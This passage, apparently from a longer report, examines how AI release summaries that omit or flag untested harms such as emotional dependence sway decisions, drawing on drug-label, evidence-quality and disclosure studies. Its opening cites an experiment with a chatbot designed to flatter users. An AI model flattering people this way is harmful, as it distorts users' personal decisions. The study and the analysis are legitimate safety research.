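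The largest of these experiments is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. Some saw a warning about this, which slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them. A study of safety summaries that measured only readers' opinions could similarly miss whether their decisions had changed.

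### The missing experiment

An experiment could recreate the manager's situation. Suppose 780 people who approve AI products at work read the same background file about an assistant. The file includes complaints from users' relatives and records of similar products, from which a careful reader would conclude that there is a 10% chance of serious emotional dependence. Everyone then receives a summary showing low risks of cyberattacks and harmful medical advice, but only half of them see a third row giving the chance of serious emotional dependence as 10%.

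The third row repeats what the file already implies, so it shouldn't much affect anyone who has used the file properly. If 60% approve the release without the row and 50% approve it with the row, leaving the row out has changed some decisions. With 390 people in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

The difference could still mean that the row made people overestimate the harm, so the researchers should also ask all participants to estimate it and see which group comes closer to 10%. They could pay participants according to what happens to the users of a simulated company, so that careless approvals can reduce their pay. Some files should include records showing that dependence is rare and mild. Otherwise, a participant who refuses every product with a missing row would appear to have excellent judgment. A third group could see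 a row marked "not tested", to test whether flagging a gap leads to better decisions than omitting the row.

Finding enough participants would be difficult. Bogucka and colleagues recruited their compliance experts through an online panel, and far fewer people have approved the release of an AI model. Researchers could get more data from a smaller group by asking each person to judge several products with different rows missing. But the consumer experiments with two cars suggest that people notice omissions more easily when they can compare descriptions, so each person's first judgment would be the best guide to how the manager would read her single page.

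## Whether knowing and stating the gaps changes decisions

People might use "being aware of the gap" to describe three different situations, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. Suppose evaluators realise before a release that they never tested for emotional dependence. If they tell nobody, the manager will make the same decision as before. If they print "emotional dependence: not tested", she will probably see the words but may still approve the release. They could also design the page so that she can't approve the release without allowing for the untested harm.

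### Helping people think of what is missing

Evaluators can report only the gaps they notice, and even experienced professionals can miss some. In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo gave hospitality managers a fault tree with six of the 12 causes in one branch removed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence*, which Russo co-wrote. The probability of those six causes should have moved to the "all other" category, but very little of it did. Like the mechanics, these managers knew the subject but gave too little weight to causes that weren't listed.

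The managers did better after they thought of further causes themselves. This fits Russo and Kolzow's conclusion that people mostly fail to think of the missing causes. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* suggests that listing causes can backfire for people who know little about the subject, but hospitality managers presumably knew enough about their business to think of real ones. Listing untested harms is therefore probably a better exercise for the evaluators than for the release manager.

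Consumer psychologists have studied other ways to make people more sensitive to missing information. According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, work by Kardes, Posavac and colleagues (2006) in *Debiasing omission neglect* showed that people are more likely to detect an omission when either the missing information or the criteria for judging the product are more prominent.

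A practical advantage of prompting people about criteria is that nobody needs to know beforehand what the summary leaves out. Before opening the evaluators' page, the manager could write down the five harms that would worry her most, then check which of them have a row. If she read the page first, its two rows would probably shape her list, as the students' lists of what matters in a bicycle reflected the description they had just read.

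Pointing out a particular omission is more direct, and Enke's on-screen reminder about hidden draws cut neglect by about half. But someone has to know about the omission and be willing to mention it. The evaluators may know, but they may be reluctant to say so because their employer wants to release the product.

### Knowledge that stays in the file

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can spend up to a year examining the evidence on a new drug, and they often know about weaknesses that doctors never hear of. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives several examples. Zometa treats high blood calcium caused by cancer. Its label warned that a dose of 8 mg, twice the approved amount, could damage the kidneys, but left out that mortality in the main trials had risen from 19% to 33% at that dose. The label for Rozerem, a sleeping pill, didn't mention that the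 leader of the FDA review team had concluded, after studies involving about 3,500 patients, that the drug's benefit was "of marginal clinical significance".

Drug companies write these labels, and the FDA reviews and approves them. The reviewers' reports are public, but they typically run to hundreds of pages and are poorly organised. A doctor who reads only the label misses whatever appears only in those reports. Similarly, if the evaluators discussed emotional dependence at length in an internal document but sent the release manager only the page with two rows, she would miss that discussion.

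Schwartz and Woloshin propose that the FDA publish a one-page summary of each drug's benefits and side effects, which they call a Drug Facts Box. They declare that they founded and hold shares in the company Informulary, so they may have a financial interest in such summaries. Their examples are still easy to check against the FDA's published reviews.

### Telling people that a drug is new

The two researchers also ran one of the largest experiments on whether stating a gap changes decisions. *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (Medical Xpress, 2011) describes the trial, in which 2,944 American adults chose between two heartburn drugs. The drugs had the same benefits and the same known side effects, but the FDA had approved one that year and the other eight years earlier.

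One group received no explanation. A second read that rare but serious side effects of a new drug may emerge only after more people have used it. A third read the same explanation plus advice to ask for a drug with a longer track record.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the older drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |
| Said the older drug was safer | 31% | 45% | 46% |
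| Did both | 26% | 41% | 40% |

About two-thirds of the people who received no explanation chose the new drug, so they can't have seen its short record as much of a drawback. Some probably assumed that FDA approval meant the drug was safe, since a quarter of all participants believed the FDA approves only drugs without serious side effects. Those participants would have found a lack of warnings reassuring.

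The explanation reduced the share choosing the new drug from 66% to 47%. Adding advice made no difference, which suggests that people could work out what to do once they knew about the uncertainty. But almost half still chose the new drug, though they had nothing to gain from it. A similar notice might influence the manager less, because she would have to give up something real, such as revenue or the assistant's benefits to users. The participants' choices were also hypothetical.

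The same people also chose between two cholesterol drugs, a choice that more closely resembles a row marked "not tested". One drug had reduced heart attacks. The other had only lowered cholesterol, and the explanation group read that nobody knew whether it would help patients feel better or live longer. Of the people who read the explanation, 71% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 59% of those who didn't. In both experiments, the explanation reduced the share of people making the less sensible choice by about 29% in relative terms (here, from 41% to 29%).

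The researchers then asked what people would do if their doctor recommended the drug that only lowered cholesterol. In the explanation group, 58% said they would ask for the other drug, compared with 49% of those without an explanation. The remaining 42% of the explanation group had read that the recommended drug's benefits were uncertain and still wouldn't have asked. A manager might similarly see "not tested" and approve the release because a colleague she trusts has recommended it.

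Giving people missing information may work better than telling them it is missing. In another trial that Schwartz and Woloshin report, 231 people saw drug advertisements with or without a Drug Facts Box. Of those who saw the boxes, 68% chose the objectively better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw standard advertisements. This difference is almost twice as large as the one in the trial on new drugs, but the two trials involved different choices, so the comparison is only suggestive.

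### What people assume about the evidence

Even when a summary has a number in every row, readers may not know how good the evidence behind each number is. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) tested what people assume about the quality of evidence when they aren't told.

Participants saw a graphic showing that eye protection reduced the chance of COVID-19 infection from 16% to 5.5%. In the second of two experiments, with 1,191 Americans, some graphics described the quality of the evidence as "high", some as "low", and some didn't mention it. Participants then gave ratings from 1 to 7.

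| Average rating | "Low" quality | Quality not mentioned | "High" quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Effectiveness of eye protection | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Likelihood of wearing it | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

Schneider and colleagues conclude that people who saw no quality label responded as if the evidence was of high quality, which is slightly too strong. The unlabeled group's average ratings for trust and effectiveness were about a third of the way from the "high" group's to the "low" group's. The difference from the "high" group could be due to chance, but the groups were small enough that a real difference of up to 0.4 points in trust is also possible. A safer conclusion is that people assumed the evidence was fairly good, or at least weren't troubled by not knowing its quality.

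As another explanation, the researchers suggest that people might assume average quality when they see no label, and then react more strongly to bad news than to good news. Either way, the information looked better without a "low" label than with one.

The evidence on behaviour is weaker. In the first experiment, with 949 people, those who saw the label "low" rated themselves less likely to wear eye protection than those who saw "high" (averages of 3.47 and 3.85). In the second experiment, no difference in this rating was large enough to rule out chance. The labels therefore changed what people thought of the evidence more reliably than what they planned to do. The warnings about a flattering chatbot had a similarly limited effect.

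A label about weak evidence can also push a safety decision in the wrong direction. The label "low quality" was applied to evidence of a benefit, so it made eye protection seem less effective. If the manager's page read "emotional dependence: high risk, low-quality evidence", she might worry less because of the label. Evaluators who print such a label should therefore say which way the true risk could differ from the estimate.

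### The wording of a warning

The term used to describe uncertainty may not matter much. In their first experiment, Schneider and colleagues compared "quality of evidence" with "certainty of evidence" and found no difference in trust, perceived effectiveness or intentions, though people rated "quality" as slightly easier to understand.

Leaving out the reason for a warning could matter more. The FDA approved the weight-loss drug Belviq while it still had questions about the drug's effect on the heart. Manufacturers had withdrawn similar drugs because they caused heart problems, and the trials of Belviq hadn't ruled out a 20% increase in heart valve problems. But doctors who read the label learned only that the drug's effect on heart disease and deaths "has not been established". Schwartz and Woloshin's *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products* contrasts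 this wording with a sentence explaining that the FDA was concerned about an increase and had required a long-term trial, to finish by 2017.

Both sentences identify the same gap, but only the longer one lets readers know which result to fear and when they will know more. The shorter one would also be true of a drug that nobody had reason to suspect. "Emotional dependence: not tested" has the same weakness. Adding "relatives of earlier users have complained" would give the manager a reason to expect bad news, and adding "no suitable test exists" would help her understand the selection rule.

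But a specific warning can draw attention away from other harms. Belviq's long-term trial found no increase in heart attacks or strokes, but in 2020 the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw the drug because more patients taking it than taking a placebo had developed cancer, a risk neither sentence mentioned.

General warnings avoid this problem because they don't name a harm. European regulators mark the information for new medicines with a black triangle and a sentence saying that the product is subject to additional monitoring. The explanation about new heartburn drugs was also general, and it affected people's choices, but it distinguished the new drug from an old one that needed no such warning. If every AI evaluation ended with "this summary may not cover all risks", the sentence wouldn't help the manager compare this assistant with any other. It would still be worth including because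 evaluators can't be more specific about harms they haven't thought of, but she would probably stop reading it after a few summaries.

Clearer instructions can also change what people do. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* cites an earlier trial of instructions for COVID-19 home tests. When quarantine was the right choice, 33% of people given the FDA-authorised instructions failed to choose it, compared with 14% of people given instructions that researchers had rewritten and tested beforehand. The size of the improvement is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 31 percentage points. The trial compared two complete sets of instructions, so it can't show how much any single caveat contributed.

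### When disclosure makes advice worse

Stating a problem can have unwanted effects on the person who states it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each person received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the person's estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high.

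Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and the people they advised estimated about $14. Advisers who were paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the people they advised didn't know about this incentive, and those people estimated about $17. When the people they advised did know, the advisers suggested about $24 and the estimates averaged about $18. People who knew about the conflict of interest took about $6 off the advice, compared with $3 for those who didn't, but the advice was $4 higher, so their estimates still ended up higher.

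Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice. They may also have felt that a warning made exaggeration more acceptable.

The advisers' exaggeration doesn't carry over directly to evaluators who flag an untested harm, because these evaluators are disclosing a gap in the evidence rather than a motive to mislead, and "not tested" contains no number to inflate. But evaluators might put less effort into testing a harm if they know they can flag it, or feel that once they have warned the manager, the rest is her responsibility.

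The other half of the finding, that people correct too little, applies more easily to safety dashboards and evaluation summaries. In the drug trial, many people read about the uncertainty and chose the new drug anyway, and Enke's reminder only partly worked.

These effects could cancel out the benefit of flagging. Suppose evaluators consider 100 serious harms over several years. If they can't flag untested harms, they might test 80 to avoid the embarrassment of an obviously short summary, and the manager would overlook the other 20. If they can flag them, they might test only 60 and flag 40. If the manager then gives each flagged harm half the weight it deserves, she neglects the equivalent of 20 harms, the same as before. Flagging would help if the evaluators kept testing 80, since she would then neglect the equivalent of only 10. This risk is a reason to monitor how many rows are marked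 "not tested" from one release to the next, but not a reason to leave those rows out.

### An empty row and a stated condition

Readers can ignore a gap even after it has been flagged. Medicine, food safety, banking and climate science have each developed a way to make that harder.

Many medical reviewers rate the quality of evidence with a system called GRADE. Its summary tables list the outcomes that matter most to patients, including those no study has measured. If the release manager's evaluators had to agree on the important harms before looking for tests, emotional dependence would have a row in their summary even without a test for it.

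Schwartz and Woloshin show how a summary can include an unknown outcome, using the example of Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis. After one year of a planned two-year trial with 942 patients, 76% of those taking the drug had no relapses, compared with 53% of those taking a placebo. The row above these figures, for "change in disability", contains only the word "Unknown". A patient can see that the drug reduces relapses and that nobody knows yet whether it prevents disability.

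Schneider and colleagues tested the kind of quality rating that GRADE uses and cite other studies on the layout of its tables, but neither of their experiments included an empty row. The cholesterol trial comes closer to testing this, because participants read that an important outcome was unknown before making a choice, although they read it in a sentence instead of a table. Chang and colleagues' experiments raise the possibility that "Unknown" would lose influence beside two percentages, just as "moderate concern" might.

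Under the European Food Safety Authority's guidance, assessors instead include as much of the uncertainty as they can in their numerical result and present whatever they can't quantify as a condition on that result. The evaluators might write that the assistant's total risk is low "provided that it causes no more emotional dependence than a search engine does". The manager would then have to decide whether to believe the condition.

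The original prescribing information for Tysabri stated that the approval was based on about one year of results and that the drug's safety and effectiveness beyond one year were unknown. Soon afterwards, the makers withdrew Tysabri because two patients had developed an unexpected and often fatal brain disease. They reintroduced it once researchers had identified risk factors, but further cases then appeared among patients who had seemed at low risk.

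The warning proved justified, but this doesn't show that it affected anyone's prescribing. A condition is harder to overlook than a footnote because it is part of the conclusion, but people can still drop it when they repeat the conclusion, as critics feared they would with the heading above the 2007 sea-level range. The drug trials don't establish how well conditions work, because they compared an explanation with no explanation and didn't vary where the explanation appeared.

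### A reserve and a separate worst case

The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, expects banks to look for "risks not in VaR", market risks that their value-at-risk models don't capture properly. A bank estimates how much it could lose from each of these risks and holds extra capital against them. If UBS had needed to do this thoroughly for its hedged mortgage slices, keeping them would have cost it money, even though its main model showed no risk.

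A reserve influences the decision even if the person making it forgets why it is there. But someone has to put a number on a risk that nobody has measured well. Limited data can sometimes provide an upper bound. Suppose 450 people have taken a drug and none has had a particular side effect. If the true chance of the side effect is *p*, the probability of seeing no cases is

(1 − *p*)⁴⁵⁰

The chance of seeing no cases among the 450 patients falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.67%, or one in 150. The evaluators can therefore be fairly confident that the side effect is rarer than that, but not that it never happens. A side effect that affects one person in 1,000 would still cause no cases among 450 patients about 64% of the time. According to Schwartz and Woloshin, trials of new drugs typically include about 450 patients and have a median length of 14 weeks. An effect that takes a year to develop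 wouldn't show up in a trial that short, however many patients took part, so the bound covers only harms that appear during the trial.

Bounds based on judgement can be much too narrow. *Managing Overconfidence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the example of an American manufacturer whose marketing staff predicted that a new factory would sell 23 to 35 units a day. The company designed the factory for that range, but a recession pushed sales well below 23 and it lost a great deal of money. A reserve for unmeasured harms could also be far too small, and a manager who sees that the evaluators have "allowed for" emotional dependence might still stop asking about it.

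Because the reserve works through a rule about capital, an experiment on how readers interpret it would miss much of its effect. Comparing the losses or investments of similar banks with and without such a rule would provide better evidence. None of the prompting and disclosure experiments provides direct evidence of the reserve's effect.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) took another approach in its 2021 report. For a scenario with very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. On the same graph, it drew a dashed line showing a rise approaching two metres if the ice sheets become unstable. The IPCC had low confidence in this estimate and considered such a rise unlikely, but couldn't rule it out.

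Readers in 2007 had to combine the numbers with the heading above them to understand that sea level might rise further, while readers in 2021 could see roughly how much further. This could help officials like those in New South Wales, who had allowed only for the part of the earlier gap that had a number. Separating the line from the likely range also makes it clear that they have different levels of evidence behind them.

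The dashed line for the extreme scenario has no precise probability, so planners could ignore it as too speculative or treat it as a forecast. Redelmeier and colleagues found that doctors overestimated the outcomes they were asked about, which suggests that a vivid worst case could receive too much weight. The drug and eye-protection trials didn't test this, because none of them showed people an extreme scenario. A useful test would be to randomly assign coastal planners to see the graph with or without the dashed line, then ask them how high to build a sea wall.

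### The release summary redrawn

The evaluators could combine several of these practices on the manager's page. Suppose they left out emotional dependence because they had no suitable test, and they think serious cases are harder to measure than mild ones. As calculated earlier, the chance of serious harm, which counts as 40 units, would then be about 15%. The measured harms still total 3 units, and the manager still refuses releases above 5.

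| Harm | What the evaluators found | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Low risk | 2 units |
| Harmful medical advice | Low risk | 1 unit |
| Emotional dependence | **Not tested.** Relatives of earlier users have complained. We have no short test, and severe cases may take months to develop. | Allowance of 6 units |
| Total | | 9 units (limit: 5) |

*Rule: No full release while the total is above 5. Until then, offer the assistant to at most 10% of users for three months, and survey them for signs of dependence.*

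The third row lists the gap, why it exists and a reason for concern. "Not tested" also needs to look different from a poor result, since only 12 of the 21 people who tried the Systemic Risk Index felt able to tell the two apart. The allowance is the highest of the estimates for the three selection rules, and the evaluators can defend it because they know why they left the harm out. It isn't a true maximum, because the chance could be higher than 15%.

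The manager no longer has to remember the relatives' messages or judge how much an empty row should worry her. If she follows the rule, she refuses the full release. The trial also carries some risk, but its expected harm is about 0.9 units if harm is proportional to the number of users.

The rule also sets how accurate the evaluators' survey must be, so the company can't close the gap with a satisfaction score. The total will fall to 5 only if the chance of serious dependence falls to 5%. Suppose the survey would detect 80% of serious problems and correctly clear 90% of minor ones. A clean result would then lower the chance from about 15% to 3.8% and the total to about 4.5, and the manager could release the assistant to everyone. If the survey would detect only half of serious problems, a clean result would leave the chance at about 9% and the total at 6.6, and she would have to keep waiting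 or find a better test.

If the more sensitive survey did find a problem, the chance would rise to about 59% and the total to more than 26 units. The evaluators should also write down in advance what happens in that case, perhaps that the engineers must change the assistant before anyone else receives it. Otherwise, after three months of preparing for a launch, people will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

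During a three-month delay, some lonely people whom the assistant would have helped will go without it, and a competitor may release something worse. The limit of 5 units should already reflect the value of a normal release, but the manager needs a way to override the rule when a delay would be unusually harmful. She could override it by writing down her reasons, so that approving the release despite the gap is at least a deliberate choice.

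The page also creates a new opportunity to pressure evaluators into lowering their estimates. If an evaluator entered 4% instead of 15% for emotional dependence, the allowance would drop to 1.6 units and the total to 4.6, which would permit a full release on Friday. The evaluators should therefore show how they arrived at the figure, and someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch should check it.
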